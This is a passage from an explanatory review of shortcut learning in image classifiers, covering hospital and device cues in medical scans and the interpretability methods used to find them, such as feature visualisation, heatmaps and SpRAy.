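The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they had trained on, but they did no better on images from Indiana. This shows that the networks used the hospital an image came from to make their predictions. Their performance in Indiana appeared to decline, but this is less certain because only 39 of the images there were positive and the margins of error are wide.

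### Portable machines

Cues of this kind also exist within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier built for this one hospital could have used the machine as a cue for pneumonia. The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they went through the X-rays by hand.

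*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an informal account by one of the team, uses heatmaps to show which parts of an image counted for or against a network's diagnosis of individual patients. In a patient with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the heart counted in favour, as it should, but so did the printed word "PORTABLE" and the technician's side marker. In another patient, X-rayed on an ordinary machine, the area around the marker counted against the diagnosis.

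The pneumonia examples were worse. The network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than it gave about 97% of the images in the dataset. It was right to rank the patient highly, but the strongest support came from the lower edges of the picture, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia.

These are a few chosen examples, and the NIH data do not record which X-rays came from portable machines, so the team could not measure how much the classifier depended on signs of a portable machine. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there would also order portable X-rays for patients too sick to get out of bed, and the shortcut would still work.

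### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and its negatives came from the NIH collection. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of the side markers or the position of the patient, therefore matched the diagnosis on all or nearly all images. Some positive images also had arrows added for publication.

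The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so infections without visible signs did not explain it.

Using data from one region did not solve the problem. The researchers also trained networks on the Valencia images, which shared a region and a research team, and these networks did poorly on the American-style dataset. The sources still differed, because the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

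To check which cues the networks used, the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one (dividing them by about 280). In another negative image, the team moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. These results are for individual images, not averages, but they show that the networks responded to the markers and to the patient's position.

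DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, at hospitals they had not trained on. If that direction is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, it can raise a detector's score at the new hospital too, so a good result on outside data does not prove that the detector has learned to recognise the disease.

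*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for such cues in the datasets themselves, using networks designed to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positives from BIMCV but their negatives from a separate collection, so the two results are compatible. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

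### Cues that nobody can point to

When a heatmap highlights a drain, an ink mark or a metal letter, a radiologist can name the cue and an experimenter can remove it. Other cues are too faint to see or spread over the whole image, and a heatmap that highlights most of the image doesn't show what the network has detected. Zech and colleagues' detector could identify the hospital without the metal tokens. When they divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

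Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove the obvious cues to which collection a chest X-ray came from. They took 100,000 images from each of four public collections, gave them the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where most markers appear. A standard network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy was 98.96% with everything but the lungs, heart and nearby vessels blacked out, and about 88% with only thin outlines of the organs. The outlines contain no film grain or scanner noise, so part of the difference between collections must lie in the patients' anatomy, their position, or the way the outlining software handled each collection. The study shows that a diagnostic network could use the source as a cue, but it did not test whether one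 does.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into tissue and records the sound that comes back. The team had images of 295 people, taken with two machines of the same model, and wanted to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They corrected the images for broken sensors and other known faults, which removed much of the visible difference between the machines. A network still told the machines apart perfectly (AUROC 1.0), and even a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres was enough for an AUROC of 0.98.

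They then trained disease classifiers on data in which the machine was correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees. The classifier trained at a correlation of 0.5 did well only on test data with a similar or stronger correlation. The share of healthy people it correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. A classifier trained without the correlation had no significant gap. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. With equal numbers of healthy and ill people and equal use of the machines, that means the machine matches the diagnosis in only 62.5% of cases. Such a weak correlation was probably enough because the disease was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, while the machine was easy to detect. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might differ less.

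Hospital records rarely help developers find cues like these. Developers usually check a classifier by comparing its performance across groups defined in the records, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this comparison misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

A cue can also reflect a patient's social position. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to tell whether American patients had public or private insurance. They used only X-rays labelled as free of disease and medical devices. They also excluded patients aged 65 and over, because older Americans qualify for public insurance by age. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.70 on 36,255 images from a Boston hospital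 and 0.68 on a smaller set from Stanford. Predictions from age, race and sex together reached at most 0.59. Among white patients alone, the Boston result was still 0.695, so race is unlikely to explain it.

The information was spread across the image. When Chen and colleagues blanked out any one ninth of each image, the AUROC of the network they used for this test barely changed, and any single ninth on its own still gave between 0.59 and 0.64. They suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care may leave faint traces in the body. They argue that differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation, because the result was strongest in data from a single hospital. But Zech and colleagues' network could tell departments apart within one hospital, so the machine or ward remains a possible source, and Chen and colleagues accept that imaging conditions may contribute. Their result,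 too, shows only what a network could use, not that insurance type affects the diagnosis of disease.

Researchers have found a suspicious cue in brain scans but could not separate it from the disease. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, using 990 scans from patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Before training, researchers commonly use software to delete the skull and everything else outside the brain, which leaves an artificial edge. This step raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%, and heatmaps showed that the networks relied mainly on the brain's boundary. When the team reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, removing the texture of the tissue, accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%.

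Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks use the brain's volume and shape, along with features that the software introduced. Those introduced features come from image processing, not from any of the four routes through patient care. However, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the boundary also contains genuine evidence. When they left the skull in and reduced the scan to black and white at the highest of three brightness thresholds, accuracy was 78.0%, close to the result for stripped scans, which suggests that the artificial edge isn't essential. The networks used the outline of the brain, but the experiments don't show how much of its value came from the disease and how much from the software.

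## Synthesising the image a class responds to most

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, synthesises an image that makes a class logit, or a single unit inside the network, respond as strongly as possible. If the image for "sheep" contains grass, grass probably raises the sheep logit. The method can reveal cues that nobody has thought of, whereas the studies of drains, side markers and surgical ink all began with a cue that somebody had noticed or suspected. It needs the trained network but no photographs, so it works even when the training data are unavailable.

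### Climbing the logit

Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the logit of the chosen class.
3. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how much the logit would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter.
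4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the logit.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the fourth step as *x* ← *x* + η ∂f(*x*)/∂*x*, where *x* is the image, f(*x*) the response and η the size of the step. The search only follows the direction that increases the response, so it ends at a local maximum, where no small change to the image can improve it, though a very different image might produce a stronger response.

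In practice the search also needs a penalty for unnatural images, called a regulariser. The full objective, in the form that *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes, is

*x*\* = argmax [z(*x*) − λR(*x*)],

where z is the class logit, R the regulariser and λ the weight given to it.

Maximising a class's logit usually works better than maximising its probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point out that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which adds nothing to the picture of the class. They add that the probability may also be harder to optimise. But a feature that raises the logits of two classes equally will appear in both of their images, even though it doesn't help distinguish them. Comparing the images of similar classes is therefore more informative than looking at one alone.

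Looking through a dataset for the photographs with the highest logit is simpler than synthesising an image, but the top photographs of sheep will show grass whether or not the classifier uses it, because that is where people photograph sheep. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. In principle, optimisation adds grass only if grass raises the logit.

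### From noise to a recognisable picture

Without a regulariser, the search produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns instead of a sheep, yet the network responds strongly to them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values. If changing any one of them by 1% of its range raises the logit by only 0.0001, then changing all of them at once, each in the direction that raises the logit, adds about 15, and the result still looks like noise.

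The network's design makes this worse. Many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones to save computation, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient and so into the picture. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say nobody fully understands the patterns. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

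A frequency penalty discourages fine patterns. The usual version, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and low for a smooth patch. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect to a frequency penalty, but both also suppress genuine detail, such as the edges of objects.

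Jitter, rotation and scaling shift, turn and resize the image slightly at random before the program computes each gradient. A pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place loses its effect after a small shift, whereas an ear remains recognisable. Over many steps, only the structure that survives these changes builds up. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%, followed by a second, smaller shift. They ran the search for 2,560 steps.

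With Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts the waves that add up to an image instead of adjusting its pixels. These waves range from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and in photographs the broad ones are much stronger. If the program scales its adjustments to match, each step alters large shapes a lot and fine texture only a little. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't change which images are local maxima, but it can change which of them the search reaches. *Back to the Baseline* describes a more recent method, MaCo, which fixes the strength of every wave at the average for a dataset and adjusts only the waves' positions.

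The strongest remedy is to search only among the outputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The results look like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the generator. This is a serious problem when looking for spurious correlations, because a generator trained on photographs has also learned that sheep stand on grass, and it may add the grass even if the classifier does not respond to it.

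A single image may also show only part of what a unit or class responds to. An image optimised for one internal unit suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and favoured differences between them, they found that the unit responded mainly to fur texture, and even to a spoon of similar texture and colour. A class image without grass is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores grass.

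### Arms, noodles and baseballs

The best-known cue found this way comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They synthesised images for several classes, starting from noise and requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. The four images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. *Inceptionism* suggests that the network may never have received a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. That is a reasonable guess, but the post includes no count of arms in the training photographs and no test on dumbbells lying on the floor. The images are good evidence that arms raised the dumbbell logit, but not that the network made mistakes as a result.

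Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did carry out such a test in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas maps the combinations of features that a network responds to. The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a network from 2014, and recorded one layer's activations (the outputs of its units) at one random position in each photograph. They arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and synthesised an image that would produce that average. They also estimated how much each cell raised or lowered each class's logit.

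To compare two similar classes, they kept only the activations that mattered to either class and sorted them by which one they favoured. Three comparisons produced surprises:

- For "scuba diver" against "snorkel", the map showed something round and metallic that also supported "steam locomotive". The network apparently used the same features for air tanks and for locomotives.
- For "great white shark" against "grey whale", features that responded to a shark's teeth and pink mouth also responded to the red stitching on a baseball.
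- For "wok" against "frying pan", noodles favoured the wok.

The team then pasted matching patches into photographs. Adding a small baseball changed the network's label for a grey whale to great white shark, and a larger one changed it to baseball. They tried ten patches per comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class, and the patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two out of five. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in a corner fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

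Only the noodles are a spurious correlation in the sense used here. Sharks don't usually appear with baseballs, so that error comes from the classifier using one feature for two purposes. Noodles probably appeared more often with woks than with frying pans in the training photographs, though Carter and colleagues suspected this without counting. The atlas also gave some indication of the size of the effect. The noodles lay closer to the middle of the map than the other examples, meaning that they favoured one class less strongly, and the noodle patch lowered the original class's score by less.

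The successful patches show that a person can find a cue in synthesised images and use it to change a classifier's answers. But the team tested only one network, and they say that not every comparison of two classes reveals such patches. An atlas also needs a large set of photographs, and it can only show features that occur in them.

### Networks that behave differently on synthesised images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's class images can be completely unrelated to how it processes photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the output of the original unit, such as "feather". When the input is synthesised, it passes on the output of another unit, such as "donut". Feature visualisation of "feather"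 then produces a donut. With a small modification, it can produce any picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Applying this method to the whole final layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick, which needed no detector, relied on synthesised images activating units much more strongly than photographs do. The team added calculations that take effect only at those higher activations. The images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

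A regulator therefore couldn't rely on class images from a company with something to hide. Developers who examine their own networks have less reason to worry, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate deception may rarely be plausible. They built the altered networks to prove that class images can fail to reflect how a network behaves, and then looked for the same mismatch in an ordinary network.

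For each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, they measured whether a class image activated the same units as photographs of that class. They used Spearman correlation, which is high when two images rank the units in a similar order. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. Class images scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. By this measure, the synthesised image of a cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity increased only in the last third.

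Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a strong objection to treating a class image as a picture of how the network normally works. The images can still be useful for finding cues, since pictures made with much the same techniques led to the noodle cue, which did change the network's answers on photographs.

### Prototype Generation

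The objection first appeared in a 2023 preprint. Tagade and Rumbelow responded later that year in *Prototype Generation* (2023) with a method designed to produce more natural activations. They adjusted the pixels directly because they found that Fourier parameterisation made the images less representative of the class. They first adjusted the noise until every class was about equally likely, so that the search began from a neutral image. They then raised the chosen logit over 512 steps while limiting the differences between neighbouring pixels.

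They also made the random changes much larger, with resizing by up to 30%, rotation by up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image. They tried 125 combinations of settings and chose the one that gave the most natural activations for the class "goldfish".

To test the method, they synthesised images for 11 other classes, picked at random. They compared the activations from each image with the average activations from 100 photographs of the same class, again using Spearman correlation but without rescaling it:

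| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised image of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On three example classes in ResNet-18, the new method's images scored between 0.53 and 0.61, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for the earlier method's images. This large improvement answers much of the objection about unnatural activations. The new images also scored slightly higher than photographs, but they aren't more natural. An image made up of what a class has in common tends to be closer to the class average than most photographs are, because each photograph has peculiarities that averaging removes. The gap between the new images and photographs in ResNet-18 was also only 0.04, while the values varied by about 0.05 or 0.06 either way. As Geirhos and colleagues say of their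 own check, failing it is a reason for distrust, but passing it doesn't guarantee reliability.

Tagade and Rumbelow then used two class images from ResNet-18 to predict its mistakes on new photographs. The image for "academic gown" prominently featured a light-skinned face. The image for "mortarboard", the flat square cap worn at graduations, had a much weaker trace of a face. They predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present, and that it would recognise gowns less reliably on darker-skinned people. They left out mortarboard photographs that also showed a gown. Both results went in the expected direction:

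| Photographs | Classified correctly | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |
| Gown on a lighter-skinned person | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gown on a darker-skinned person | 60% | 0.54 |

The evidence for the mortarboard prediction is fairly good. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs, but with 50 in each group the gap of 22 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, which chance rarely produces. The probability of "academic gown" also rose fivefold, so the network made the specific mistake expected from the class images. But a cap on someone's head may be smaller in the frame, or tilted differently, than a cap photographed alone, and covering the face in the same photographs would show whether the face itself was responsible.

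The sample is too small to support the prediction about skin colour. Tagade and Rumbelow report collecting 50 photographs for each group, so the difference of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +31 points, so there may be no difference. The sample may also have been smaller than reported, because 72.5% of 50 isn't a whole number. The percentages would fit 29 and 24 correct answers out of 40, which would make the interval wider. If the true gap were 12.5 points, a study would need about 220 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The prediction may well be right, since they also report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in ImageNet's training photographs.

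### What the highest point leaves out

Even a perfectly natural class image would reveal little about how often a cue determines the prediction. In the 95%/85% example, the cue moves the log-odds for class A up or down by 2.94, and the core feature moves them by 1.73. Maximising the log-odds sets both to the values that favour A, so the class image contains both. If the two weights were swapped, the class image would still contain both, but the cue could no longer outweigh the core feature in any photograph.

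The class image doesn't depend on the images the classifier is applied to either. With the original weights, the cue outweighs the core feature in 18.5% of images from the training source and 50% of a balanced test set, but the class image is the same for both. It can show that a cue drives the logit, but measuring how often the cue changes the answer requires testing the classifier on real or edited photographs.

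Geirhos and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and how strong those responses are, and wants to predict its response to another image. Guessing the midpoint of those two responses is wrong by at most half the range between them. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between. The result also holds for much simpler functions than neural networks, including ones that only increase.

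Tagade and Rumbelow concede that they have no answer to the altered networks, but reply that ordinary testing offers no guarantee either, since two classifiers can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. This is true, but a random test set at least gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of how often a classifier fails on similar images, which a class image does not. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and combining it with other methods, including real images.

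In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. In their online experiment, 323 people answered more than 12,000 questions about units inside InceptionV1. Each question showed nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph. A square covered a different part of each copy, filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. Participants chose which copy they thought would activate the unit more strongly.

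| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% |
| Both kinds together | 67% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, and choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the public, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

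This weakens the argument that synthesised images are better than photographs at separating causes from things that accompany them, but it applies less directly to class images. The units in the experiment had no names and often no obvious meaning, whereas someone looking at the image for "dumbbell" knows what a dumbbell looks like and can see that an arm isn't part of it. Experiments in which people search for a hidden cue are closer to that task.

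### Generators and diffusion models

Since 2023, much of the work has used generators to make the pictures easier to read. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied a method called StylEx to eight medical tasks. They trained a classifier, then trained a generator to reproduce its images so that the classifier gave the copies the same answers as the originals. The generator has many internal settings, each tending to control one visible attribute. They turned each setting up and down on many images and recorded how the classifier's probability changed. They ranked the attributes by the share of images in which the probability shifted by more than 0.15, and a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then interpreted the top ones.

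Some of the attributes were signs that doctors already use, such as an enlarged left ventricle in abnormal chest X-rays. Others looked like spurious cues. In photographs of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner attribute was correlated with the prediction that the patient was female, so the panel suspected the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex.

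The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected whether the classifier labelled it abnormal. The panel thought this might be because images from portable machines vary more in exposure. However, the paper is inconsistent about the direction, attributing the effect to over-exposure in one place and under-exposure in others. The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and at least one did not fit all the results. In a classifier that predicted patients' race, the position of the collarbones had the opposite effect to what the panel would have expected from portable X-rays.

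StylEx's ranking counts images, so it partly shows how widely a cue matters. But it counts how often an artificial change of a fixed size shifts the probability, not how often the eyeliner patients wear changes a result. StylEx also requires a new generator for each dataset and works best on standardised images. Adding or removing a single device, such as a pacemaker, tests a suspected cue more directly.

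In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) return to synthesising images for a whole class without any data. They say activation maximisation has progressed slowly partly because its pictures are hard to interpret, and that the field has largely moved to heatmaps. Their program adjusts a text prompt instead of pixels. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, a diffusion model (a generator that turns text into pictures) draws the result, and the classifier scores it. The gradient runs back through the whole chain to change the words. Another model then uses captions of the successful images to write a report on the classifier's likely biases.

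In one study, 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and from an earlier diffusion method with heatmaps of the classifier's features. They more often found DEXTER's images similar to the heatmaps in meaning or context, and the earlier method's images similar in shape, colour or texture. The study tested whether the images resemble another explanation, but not whether the cues in them change the classifier's answers.

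Prompts also limit what the method can find. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes text as an information bottleneck, because the pictures can contain only what the words convey. It is easy to describe an arm holding a dumbbell, but hard to describe the faint traces a network uses to identify a hospital or a scanner.

Zhou and colleagues guide a diffusion model directly by the response of an internal feature, without text. They also stop looking for a single best image. If p(*x*) describes how common an image *x* is among natural images and s(*x*) is the feature's response, they draw samples in proportion to

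p(*x*) · exp(β s(*x*)).

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary images, and larger values favour images with a stronger response. A proof shows that, for a given average response, no other distribution stays closer to natural images by a standard measure of distance. The method has been tried on features of DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model.

Such realism makes spurious correlations harder to find. Suppose a feature responds to sheep and ignores grass. The exponential factor is then the same for a sheep on grass as for an equally visible sheep in a barn, so the samples will show grass around sheep as often as natural images do. The presence of grass in the samples therefore wouldn't show that the feature responds to it. To tell whether it does, one would have to check whether grass appears more often in the samples than in ordinary pictures of sheep.

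*HSFM* (2026) allows such a comparison by adjusting a photograph's CLIP embedding, the list of numbers by which CLIP represents the image, and having a diffusion model draw a picture from both the original and the adjusted embeddings. Anything the diffusion model adds regardless of the adjustment should usually appear in both pictures, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the adjustment. For a classifier trained on celebrity portraits in which the researchers had strengthened the spurious correlations, the adjustment turned some men without blond hair into women without blond hair. The apparent sex changed while the hair stayed the same, which suggests that sex was the cue, but the published pictures are only a handful of examples and don't show how often this happens.

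## Heatmaps and internal features

A heatmap marks the pixels in a real image that contributed to the classifier's output. A synthesised class image shows what could raise a logit, but not what raised it for a particular photograph. Heatmaps need no extra training, so a program can produce one for every picture in a dataset and sort them by the classifier strategy they reveal. Other methods examine the network's internal activations, which can expose a cue that appears in different places in different pictures or has no specific location.

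### From the logit back to the pixels

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. That layer has many filters, each of which produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map and then adds the maps up:

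αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(*i*, *j*)

heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(*i*, *j*))

Here y is the class logit, Aₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is the average of the gradients, so it is large when the logit rises steeply with that filter's response.

Suppose that in a heatmap for the class "sheep", a grass filter has a weight of 0.5 and a wool filter a weight of 0.2. A cell of pure grass with a grass response of 4 gets 2.0, while a cell on the animal with a wool response of 6 gets 1.2, so the grass appears brighter than the sheep. Cells with a negative total are left blank, which hides evidence against the class. The heatmap is also coarse, because the grid in networks of the time had 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard image.

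Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps showed the right part of the picture, but identifying the cue as sex also required the counts of men and women and the pattern of mistakes, because a highlighted face could have meant that the network was using age or glasses.

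Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself, and goes all the way back to individual pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron *i*, one layer below, contributed to its activation. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and received 3 units from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The program starts with the logit and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the image. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixels' scores add up to the logit. Scores can be negative, which makes evidence against the class visible. The denominator can come close to zero, so practical versions add a small constant or treat positive and negative contributions separately,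 and the heatmap depends partly on that choice.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes. A part's score is the change it causes when revealed, averaged over every order in which the parts could be revealed. Suppose the logit for a collapsed lung is 0 with both the lung and a chest drain hidden, 2 with only the drain visible, 1 with only the lung visible and 2.5 with both visible. Revealing the drain adds 2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes after the lung, so its score is 1.75. The lung's score is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The two scores add up to 2.5, the logit with both visible.

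An image divided into 50 parts has about 10¹⁵ combinations of hidden and visible parts, so in practice a program tries only a sample. It also has to fill the hidden parts with something, such as grey, and the network may not have been trained on such pictures. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to locate cues in vision transformers because they knew of no reliable way to propagate relevance back to the pixels in those networks. They first divided each image into patches of similar pixels, so the heatmap could not be finer than the patches.

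All three methods show where the evidence lies in an image, but not which feature there matters. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) give an example in which the heatmap for one neuron covered both a cougar and some wires, so it was unclear which the neuron responded to. They then used a form of feature visualisation, altering the image to make the neuron respond more strongly, and found that it responded to the wires.

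### Sorting heatmaps to find an odd strategy

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a class by similarity. The program shrinks each heatmap (to 20 by 20 cells in their main experiments) and links it to the few most similar to it. It records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair, and puts each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal of a matrix D. Then it computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, or of a rescaled version.

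If the heatmaps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. In real data a few links usually cross between groups, so four groups produce four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump to the fifth. A person then looks at examples from each group to work out what the classifier was using.

The best-known case is a horse classifier. (The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns and separates the classes with a linear rule. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and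 80.45% for the older design. (Average precision is high when the true cases come at the top of a ranked list.)

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these all came from the same online collection of horse photographs. The benchmark had been widely used for years, but nobody had reported the tags.

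When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer included "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's answer. These are individual examples, but across the test images the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one.

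A tag in a fifth of the pictures can't explain an average precision of 80%. SpRAy showed what else the classifier used by sorting its heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other signs of a riding event. Neither the photographs themselves nor the network's heatmaps separated into these groups, so the groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier worked, and not simply which pictures looked alike.

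The researchers had already noticed the tag by hand, so the horse case shows that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes better tested whether it could discover a new one. The network needed square inputs, so the team had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use. Nobody had spotted this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy separated the heatmaps that highlighted the strips into a distinct group. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

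SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best for a cue that stays in one place. Pahde and colleagues tried it on images of skin. Heatmaps of images with a dark circle from the microscope, which always appears around the edge, formed a clear group. Rulers could appear anywhere, so their heatmaps were scattered among the others. When they grouped the same images by the relevance of the network's internal neurons, the ruler images came together, because a neuron that responds to rulers does so wherever the ruler is.

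### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

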